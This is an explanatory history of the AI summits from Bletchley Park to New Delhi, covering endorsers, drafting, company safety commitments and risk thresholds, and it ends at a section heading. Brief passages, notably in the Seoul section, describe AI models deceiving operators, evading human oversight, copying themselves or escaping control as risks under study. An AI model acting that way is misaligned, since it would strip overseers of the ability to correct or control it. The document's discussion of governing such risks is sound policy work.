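# The AI Summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, 2023 to 2026

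## What the AI summits are and what a summit can produce

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each held one since. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. The series has no founding treaty and no permanent organisation to run it. Each host picks the theme, invites the guests and drafts any documents that governments are asked to endorse, so the four summits so far have differed considerably in size, subject and results.

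### Frontier AI and the reasons for meeting in 2023

The summits' original subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write, program, translate and answer questions, while a narrow one does a single job such as reading X-rays. The definition in the Bletchley Park meeting's joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm. Six months later, the law firm Freshfields gave a definition that leaves out narrow systems, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Under both definitions, the models that count as frontier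 AI change as the technology improves, and a model at the frontier in November 2023 is nowhere near it now. Governments therefore don't have to amend the definition every year, but companies have no test for deciding whether a particular model falls under it.

In the week before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that better chips and more computing power were driving AI forward at unprecedented speed. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year and thought there was little time to act. They also thought that governments had only a fragmented understanding of what these systems could do. In the declaration, they worried mainly that people would misuse the models, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that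 developers would lose control of systems that did not do what humans intended. Since many such risks cross borders, they concluded that no country could deal with them alone.

Other forums, including the UN, the G7 and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), already discussed AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) argues that the summits filled a gap because none of those forums dealt specifically with the most capable systems. But many participants at Bletchley Park asked for equal urgency on harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and false information, and the disagreement about scope has continued throughout the series.

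### The four summits and their endorsers

To endorse a summit text, or to sign it, means here that a government lets its name stand under it. Nobody signs a treaty.

| Date | Host | Official name | Endorsers | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
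| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-host | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company pledges |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
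| 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

Sources give other figures for every one of these meetings, usually because some count only countries while others add the EU and international organisations. Bletchley Park, for example, has either 28 or 29 endorsers. Seoul produced two texts with different lists, both of which appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares 29 signatories at Bletchley Park with 11 in Seoul and 61 in Paris. The 11 are from the leaders' list, and the ministers' text of the following day carried 28 names, so the apparent collapse in support in 2024 comes from counting only the leaders' list.

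The official list for Paris has 60 names in both the English version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries. It includes UNESCO, the OECD, several research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face, lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia.

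More countries joined the New Delhi declaration after the leaders had left. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations, 88 in total. Two days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The current list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) also includes Colombia, for a total of 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. A count from any of these summits therefore needs a date and a note of who it includes.

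### How governments agree a summit text

The host writes a first draft and sends it to the other governments. Their sherpas, the officials who negotiate summit texts for heads of government, reply with objections and new wording. The host revises the draft and recirculates it until enough governments accept it. Leaders or ministers, who usually wrote none of it, then endorse the text at the summit.

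Most of this happens in private, but the EU's part is documented because the European Commission needs the member governments' approval before it can endorse anything on the Union's behalf. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the dates for Paris. The Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it meant to take part, and on 2 December it received authority to negotiate. It discussed drafts with the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and submitted a final version on 4 February. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

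The wording changed again after the EU's vote. In the version the Council circulated on 7 February, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance. In the published statement, they only take note of discussions in other forums. The change is small, but a larger one could have forced the Commission to go back to 27 governments over a weekend.

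India left less of the drafting to the end. The revised draft of 10 February 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost word for word the text that governments endorsed nine days later. Apart from spelling and grammar, the differences concern the endorsers. The draft had a blank for the number of countries, and the final version gives no number, so India could keep adding names without changing the text.

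A host can also publish a summary in its own name without anyone else's consent, and these summaries often contain the bolder ideas. In the British summary from Bletchley Park, multiple participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, a point that does not appear in the declaration those same governments negotiated.

### The five kinds of product

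A **declaration** sets out what the endorsing governments jointly believe and intend. The Bletchley Declaration is the model for the series. A declaration commits only the governments that endorse it, and only by their public word. Failure is obvious when a government declines to endorse, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris, where CSIS observed that the two absences dominated the news. Failure after the summit is much harder to spot, because verbs such as "affirm" and "recognise" don't describe actions that anyone could check. One of the few dated promises in the Bletchley text was to meet again in 2024, and governments kept it.

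Ministers can go into more detail than leaders, and a **ministerial statement** often reads like a work plan. In Seoul, the ministers of 27 countries and the EU's representative addressed thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of risk, or model capabilities used as proxies for them, that would be intolerable without safeguards. They planned to identify these thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. This bound the participating ministries only weakly, because they could miss an ambition without breaking a promise. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, used firmer wording than the statement, saying that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". A sign of failure would be reaching the Paris summit with no published proposals. The Paris statement does not mention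 thresholds, which is a bad sign but does not prove that nobody worked on them.

**Company pledges** commit the firms that make them, with governments as witnesses. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which 16 companies in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, with rules for assessing severe risks from their models and acting on what they find. Concern for their reputations and the prospect of stricter law if pledges fail give companies reason to comply. A promise to publish a document is easier to check than a declaration, but whether a company has kept it can still depend on how the pledge is read. Velasco and colleagues describe the companies' task as presenting their frameworks in Paris. CSIS found that many of the firms had complied, but that none presented its framework at the event.

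Pledges to give access are harder for outsiders to check than pledges to publish a document. At Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Almost six months later, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's testing institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

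The obligation to produce a **commissioned report** rests on the ministry that orders it and the people who write it. Britain's science and technology ministry asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair an assessment of what frontier AI can do and what risks it carries, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. It was first called the "State of the Science" report and is now the International AI Safety Report. A missed deadline would be obvious, and so far there has been none. The ministers in Seoul looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit, and it came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days ahead. However, governments don't have to accept the findings or use them. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration refers to the report, although an edition came out shortly before each.

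The last kind is a **new body or fund**. In Seoul, the leaders said they aimed to build a network for the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies that test advanced models. By the Paris summit it had ten founding members and was holding its second meeting, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Only members and donors take on duties, under the body's rules and any funding agreements, and some of those agreements may be legally enforceable. A declaration can also announce a body that most of its endorsers do not join. The Paris text launched a platform for public-interest AI, meaning AI built and shared mainly for collective benefit, and lists nine of its 58 endorsing countries as founders. A new body or fund fails if the money never arrives or the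 body stops meeting.

### What "voluntary" and "non-binding" mean

A commitment is voluntary if a government or company may decline to join it without breaking any rule. It is non-binding if joining creates no legal duty. No parliament has to ratify a non-binding commitment, and no court can enforce it. A treaty does create legal duties for the states that join it, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, was negotiating one on AI when the summits began.

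Calling a declaration "voluntary" or "non-binding" makes little difference to its legal force. The New Delhi Declaration uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, while the Bletchley Declaration uses neither word and is no more binding. The repetition reassures governments that worry about their obligations growing over time, which probably helps persuade more of them to endorse the declaration.

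Governments accept the weakness because it lets a wide range of countries agree quickly. The EU took eleven weeks from its first notice to its approval of the Paris text, whereas a treaty can take years. In New Delhi, the United States and China could both endorse the same text.

Reputation is part of why anyone keeps a promise that nobody can enforce. Velasco and colleagues think that regular summits keep governments and companies accountable, since each meeting brings them back before the same audience. This is the judgement of people close to the process. Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind are among the co-authors, and organisers of earlier summits attended the workshop behind the paper. Their argument also depends on the next host wanting to ask about old promises.

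Reciprocity gives some states a more direct motive. The leaders in Seoul wanted cooperation on safety science to be based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and suggested sharing information about models and building tests together. A government that withholds its own results can expect to receive fewer from others. This incentive is strongest for countries with a testing institute and weak for those with nothing to share.

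Governments can also use a summit text at home. British ministers reported the Bletchley products to the UK Parliament, so members could ask about them later. Officials can cite an endorsed sentence when they argue for a budget or a law. Velasco and colleagues found a similar effect inside companies, where the summits had given internal safety teams more influence. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has built on the summit commitments. Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledges but added, in a statement that Tech Monitor (2024) quoted, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

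## Starting the series: the British plan and the Bletchley Park summit of 2023

### From the spring of 2023 to the summit

In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed holding a global summit in Britain on the ethical use of AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Nothing came of it at the time. As late as March 2023, Sunak's ministers planned to leave AI to existing regulators and thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In April they committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, largely to build Britain's own capability in such models and spread their use.

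In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in Downing Street. Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives discussed existential risk, roughly the chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. The summit they helped to suggest would examine their own companies' products. On 30 May all three endorsed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Joe Biden in Washington.

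The taskforce changed direction in the same weeks. On 18 June Sunak appointed a new chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built such models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. When he arrived, the science and technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Eleven weeks later the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, and by 30 October they had 150, according to Hogarth (2023). By then ministers had renamed it the Frontier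 AI Taskforce to reflect its new job of evaluating severe risks.

By August, Sunak also had two envoys, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to negotiate with governments and companies. Cyprus Mail's *Britain will host AI summit at WW2 code breaking centre* (2023) described Clifford as a technology entrepreneur and Black as a former senior diplomat. Clifford became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board as well, which linked the taskforce's research to the summit preparations.

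The public learned little until September, and UKTN's *Government lays out AI Safety Summit objectives* (2023) noted that the government had faced criticism for this. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for further international cooperation, safety measures for individual organisations, areas for joint research, and a showcase of what safe AI could do for the world. A two-day meeting could plausibly achieve all five, and none required a country to change its laws. Formal talks with other governments began that week, which left about eight weeks to agree a text.

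A week before the meeting, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a paper meant to give everyone the same facts. It sorts the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its main argument is that more computing power and data make a model predictably better at guessing the next word of a text, and raise its average performance on other tasks, but nobody could predict which particular abilities a larger model would gain. Users also kept finding abilities that tests before release had missed. The paper also argues that a company racing its competitors has too little reason to spend on safety, because the developer of an unsafe model bears only part of the harm and society bears most of it.

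The paper acknowledged that many experts thought a loss of control very unlikely, and that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match humans across the board within twenty years. It also stated that it was not government policy. This probably made it more useful to the envoys, since a government could accept it as a basis for discussion without accepting a British position.

### Britain's motives

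Alarm about severe risk is the best-supported motive for the summit, because the government committed money and staff to the problem as well as speaking about it. The government's science office began consulting experts on frontier AI in April, two months before the summit was announced, and GO-Science (2023) thanked more than 50 of them in the resulting paper. The intelligence services also contributed assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned on 26 October that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely.

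In the same speech, Sunak told people not to lose sleep over these risks and declined to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, found it inconsistent that a prime minister who warned of threats to "our way of life" was proposing no binding rules for the companies concerned.

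Ministers were open about wanting a role for Britain after Brexit. The UK government's June announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, presented departure from the EU as an advantage that let Britain act "more quickly and agilely". Five days later Sunak was due to tell an industry audience that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation, which Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) interpreted as a bid to host a future global regulator. Ritchie and colleagues explain why a country in Britain's position might turn to hosting. It lacked America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to set rules for a huge market, and China's economic weight, but it was well able to bring the others together. The idea of a global regulator had disappeared by September, and none of the summit's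 five objectives mentions one.

The same June announcement also advertised Britain to investors. Ministers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices and that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI. The British economy was weak, and Sunak was looking to technology for growth. In October he linked safety to growth, arguing that leadership in safe AI would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment". The wish for investment fits his reluctance to regulate at least as well as his stated reason does, since the companies he wanted to attract could easily have gone elsewhere.

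The evidence that Sunak called the summit to improve his own standing is weaker. He had to call an election by January 2025, and parts of the October speech sound like a campaign speech. He promised to do "the right thing, not the easy thing" and told listeners that they could trust him with long-term decisions. This shows that he hoped to gain from the summit, but not that he called it for that reason. Any gain was small, because he lost the election in July 2024.

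### The narrow scope and the objection about present harms

The summit's scope narrowed as the date approached. In June ministers planned to consider the risks of AI "including frontier systems". By late August, the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* described the topic as AI risks "especially at the frontier". In September ministers limited the meeting to risks that the most powerful systems create or make significantly worse. By October they had singled out two risks, misuse and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, gives helping someone plan a biological attack or a cyberattack as an example of misuse, and describes loss of control as a danger from advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions.

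The organisers wanted a narrow scope partly so they could move quickly, since they expected much more powerful models soon. They also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, which were already addressing other harms. A narrow scope was also practical for anyone who might later want rules. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the reasoning was that training the most capable models took so much computing power that a government could concentrate on a handful of them and leave most AI companies alone.

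Critics thought the scope left out most of the AI that was affecting people. After Sunak's October speech, the Science Media Centre, a British service that supplies journalists with scientists' views, circulated a comment from an expert who said that task-specific AI was far more common than frontier AI and carried most of the same risks. The expert also complained that the plans would identify problems over time but had no mechanism to limit the damage. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported a wider worry among experts that speculative catastrophes were drawing attention away from harm already happening. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), doubted the forecasts because extrapolation often gives results no better than chance. Others feared that regulating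 only frontier AI would concentrate power in a few hands.

The organisers replied that they did not mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or the automation of jobs. They considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies, which in Britain's case meant the white paper of March 2023.

This reply is stronger internationally than domestically. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7 had just produced a code of conduct for developers. In Britain, the white paper relied on existing regulators without giving them new law to enforce, and Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee of 2018, had already dismissed it as "toothless exhortation". Ministers then held back their response to the public consultation on the white paper to take account of the summit, as they told members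 in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). They promised the response by the end of 2023 but published it in February 2024, so the summit delayed, at least slightly, the process that was supposed to deal with everything it left out.

The two sets of problems were also hard to separate. The government's own discussion paper said that a biased model can be seen as an alignment problem, meaning a failure to make an AI system behave as its developers intend. On that view, discrimination and loss of control are partly the same technical problem at different levels of severity, and research on one should help with the other. The critics' case is then mostly about attention and money, in particular whether ministers who spend two days on catastrophic risk will give less time to everything else. Neither side had much evidence on that in 2023.

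### The short guest list

The organisers planned for around 100 participants because they wanted "a small and focused discussion", but about 150 came. They looked for a small number of governments that had already thought about the subject. In the summer they still spoke of "like-minded" nations, in the words of UKTN's *Bletchley Park to host UK's AI safety summit in November* (2023), but they later decided to invite China.

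To hear from more people, the government held four official events in October with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society. The public could also put questions to Clifford on X and to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, on LinkedIn. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a ministerial statement to Parliament the week after the summit, Scully (2023) credited these discussions with shaping the outcome and counted hundreds of British contributors. But the published aims were fixed before the October events, which limited what contributors could change. Civil society groups also protested in an open letter about who had been left out.

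One argument for the short list is that every country at the summit endorsed the declaration. Getting 28 governments and the EU to agree in eight weeks is difficult, and each extra delegation would have brought its own objections. But the short list also weakened the summit's claim to speak for the world. Some 165 members of the United Nations had no seat, and only three of the 28 countries were African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Scully answered this indirectly by noting that the endorsers represented most of the world's population and economy, which is true largely because China and India both attended.

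### Reading the Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the opportunities of AI and then turns to harms from AI already in use. The governments mention housing, employment, health and justice as areas where people encounter AI every day, and they affirm "the necessity and urgency" of dealing with bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content. But the declaration contains no plan for addressing these harms. The governments welcome the work of other forums, and their own agenda covers only frontier AI.

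The Bletchley Declaration goes further on frontier AI. Besides misuse and loss of control, it warns that these systems could amplify disinformation. It attributes the danger partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do. Its most quoted sentence describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The United States and China both endorsed it. The sentence doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and it omits the words "extinction" and "superintelligence", which Sunak had used in his speech six days earlier, so a government whose advisers thought extinction far-fetched could still agree to it.

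According to the declaration, companies that develop frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments "encourage" everyone involved to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but they name no company and do not say what should happen to one that falls short. Still, by placing the duty on developers, the declaration gave the hosts of later summits a basis for asking companies for specific promises.

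The governments' own undertakings are mostly about continuing to work together. They resolve to cooperate more closely and bring in more countries. Their agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on risk, including tests and expertise inside government. They also agree to support an international research network on frontier safety, keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times, including in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which a government could argue it has kept without ever acting.

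The declaration sets no limits on models, requires no licensing and provides no budget. It does not mention military AI, although participants noted the subject in passing, according to the UK government's summary. It also does not mention open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Participants debated these but did not agree on whether the gain in transparency outweighed the danger.

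Some participants wanted much more. One suggestion was for governments to presume certain models dangerous until developers proved them safe, so that each would have to pass through "gates" before release. Another was for governments to test models early in training as well as shortly before they go on sale. Participants also proposed official limits on how often a system may fail or surprise its users, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. None of these proposals went into the declaration. The participants agreed to return to them in South Korea and France, which did not require opponents to concede anything.

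### Two safety institutes and a scientific report

The summit's most solid results came in separate announcements. On 2 November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. Sunak had announced it a week earlier as the first of its kind in the world. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The planned evaluations covered both sides of the dispute about scope. Staff would test whether systems could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and whether they could deceive or escape their operators. They would also examine bias, manipulation and effects on democracy, and test how easily users could get round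 a model's safeguards.

Ministers gave the institute few powers. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and has no say over whether a company releases a model. The government could therefore set it up quickly, without a new law, and companies could easily welcome it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all praised it in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. But its limited powers also left it dependent on companies for access to their models, under a plan for joint testing that governments and developers agreed the same day. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has seen the institute's work closely, though he is not a neutral observer because it tests his company's models. He later said he would have expected such a body to go badly wrong, but that it worked as fast as a start-up.

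In the same week, the White House created an American AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Biden had just signed an executive order requiring developers of models more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, presented the British and American institutes as a joint decision with Vice President Kamala Harris, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that they would work "in lockstep". Singapore also agreed to collaborate with the British institute on testing. These arrangements were a good start for cooperation, but the American institute was a mild setback for Britain's hope of being the world's hub for AI safety,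 because the country where most frontier developers are based would now have its own testing body.

The scientific report grew out of a somewhat more ambitious proposal. In October Sunak had proposed a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit and inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. At Bletchley Park the countries agreed to support a report that the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes as "international, independent and inclusive". Britain housed the secretariat in its new institute, and the nominated experts were to advise Yoshua Bengio's academic writers instead of writing the report themselves.

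The writers were to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. Governments might have objected to being told what to do, so this restriction is probably why all of them, including the United States and China, could support the report. The arrangement was less independent of Britain than the climate panel is of any single state. Bengio already sat on the taskforce's advisory board and had commented on the discussion paper. But one ministry could start work at once, while a new intergovernmental panel would first have needed rules, members and a budget.

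Britain also announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, with Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation among its partners. South Korea agreed to co-host what Scully called a "mini virtual Summit" within six months, and France was to host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley Park.

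## Turning principles into specific pledges: the Seoul summit of 2024

At Bletchley Park, governments said companies were responsible for the safety of frontier AI but did not specify what they should do. South Korea and Britain, the co-hosts of the next summit, tried to get specific promises in writing. On 21 May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a meeting of leaders by video link, and ministers met the next day in Seoul.

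As late as April, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, sceptics were predicting a "diminished and largely irrelevant" successor to Bletchley Park. Yoon had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted the focus on safety. The complaint applies more to the leaders' declaration than to the other texts. Most of the promises that anyone could check later were about safety, and companies made the most specific ones.

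### Four texts with different endorsers

| Text | Date | Endorsers | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals |
| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science | 21 May | The same leaders | Cooperation between AI safety institutes |
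| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | Published safety frameworks with thresholds |

In the statement of intent, an annex to the declaration, the leaders proposed that their countries monitor safety incidents, share technical resources and make their testing methods compatible, so that one country could use another's results. In the declaration, they "welcome" this annex but only "note" the companies' commitments. In diplomatic drafting, to note a document is to acknowledge it without approving its contents, so the governments remained free to ask companies for more.

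All ten of the leaders' countries also endorsed the ministerial statement, along with 17 others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China joined the ministers' discussions but did not sign.

The 16 companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). The similarly named Seoul AI Business Pledge is a separate document that deals with responsible AI in general. It came from 14 South Korean and international firms, according to Computer Weekly.

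### What the companies promised

Three companies already had the kind of policy the hosts wanted. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The hosts were asking the rest of the industry to do what its leaders already did, which probably made it easier to get 16 signatures.

The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. Under the first, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they release it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, who will use it and how well its safeguards work.

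The second commitment is to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them. Companies must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. They must also explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. The third commitment is to describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds. These include changing how the model behaves and protecting its weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run a copy of the model.

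Commitment four covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The company itself judges whether safeguards would bring the risk below the threshold, and it may continue only if they would. If no safeguard can do this, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise not to develop matters because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developers could lose control of it, before its release.

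The other four commitments support these. Under the fifth and sixth, companies will keep investing in better methods and give staff the responsibility and resources to carry out the promises. Under the seventh, they will report publicly on what they have done, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". Under the eighth, they will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking compliance, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders do.

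The only deadline in the text was for publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. The text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why.

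### The ministers' parallel pledge

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, explained in the UK government's press release how the ministers' plan to identify thresholds fitted with the companies' pledges. Companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, read the plan as a sign that governments were willing to challenge the limits industry sets for itself. That is possible, but the ministers did not say so, and they intended to work on the thresholds with industry.

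The ministers gave two examples of abilities that could pose a severe risk. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state groups in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability to evade human oversight, for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without permission. These match the two dangers Britain had singled out before Bletchley Park, misuse and loss of control. For the second, the ministers referred to a model's "propensity" as well as its capability, since a model that could deceive its operators might not tend to do so.

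Computer Weekly said that the statement lacked specificity. The word "meaningfully" illustrates the problem, because a good library also meaningfully assists a chemist. To turn the ministers' examples into thresholds, someone would have to decide how much help is too much, and what baseline to measure it against.

### A worked example of a severe-risk threshold

Safety engineers usually define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so a risk threshold sets how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of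 the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A government can apply the same method to an AI model, as in this example with invented figures. The government decides that no single model may add more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Experts estimate this probability at 100 in 100,000 without the model, and at 105 in 100,000 if a company releases the model without safeguards. The model would add 5 in 100,000, five times the limit, so the company may not release it without safeguards.

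The company then builds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and it checks the identity of users who work in biology. In tests, these measures together appear to remove 90% of the added risk. The remaining risk is 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 in 100,000, or half the limit, so the company may release the model. If the measures removed only 70%, the remaining risk would be 1.5 in 100,000, and the company would have to improve them or withhold the model. The measures must remove at least 80% to meet the limit, because 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 in 100,000. A careful company would aim higher because the estimates could be wrong, and Raman and colleagues recommend building such a safety margin into every threshold.

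The calculation is easy once someone has chosen the limit, but regulators disagree widely about where to set it. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British standard for transporting dangerous substances under which a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. The invented limit lies between the two. Under a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels, even one in a billion is unacceptable, and that is 10,000 times lower than the invented limit. The choice depends on how much benefit people expect from the activity, how much safeguards cost and how cautious they want to be when the estimates are poor.

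The risk a model adds also depends on the starting point it is measured from. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model without a filter, a company could release its own without one too, arguing that this adds almost no risk because an attacker would simply use the other model. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers do use different starting points, including competitors' models and their own earlier ones. Total risk can then keep rising without any single release looking dangerous. Even with a fixed starting point, ten companies that each used their full allowance would together add about 10 in 100,000 without any of them breaking the limit.

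### Why companies use capability thresholds

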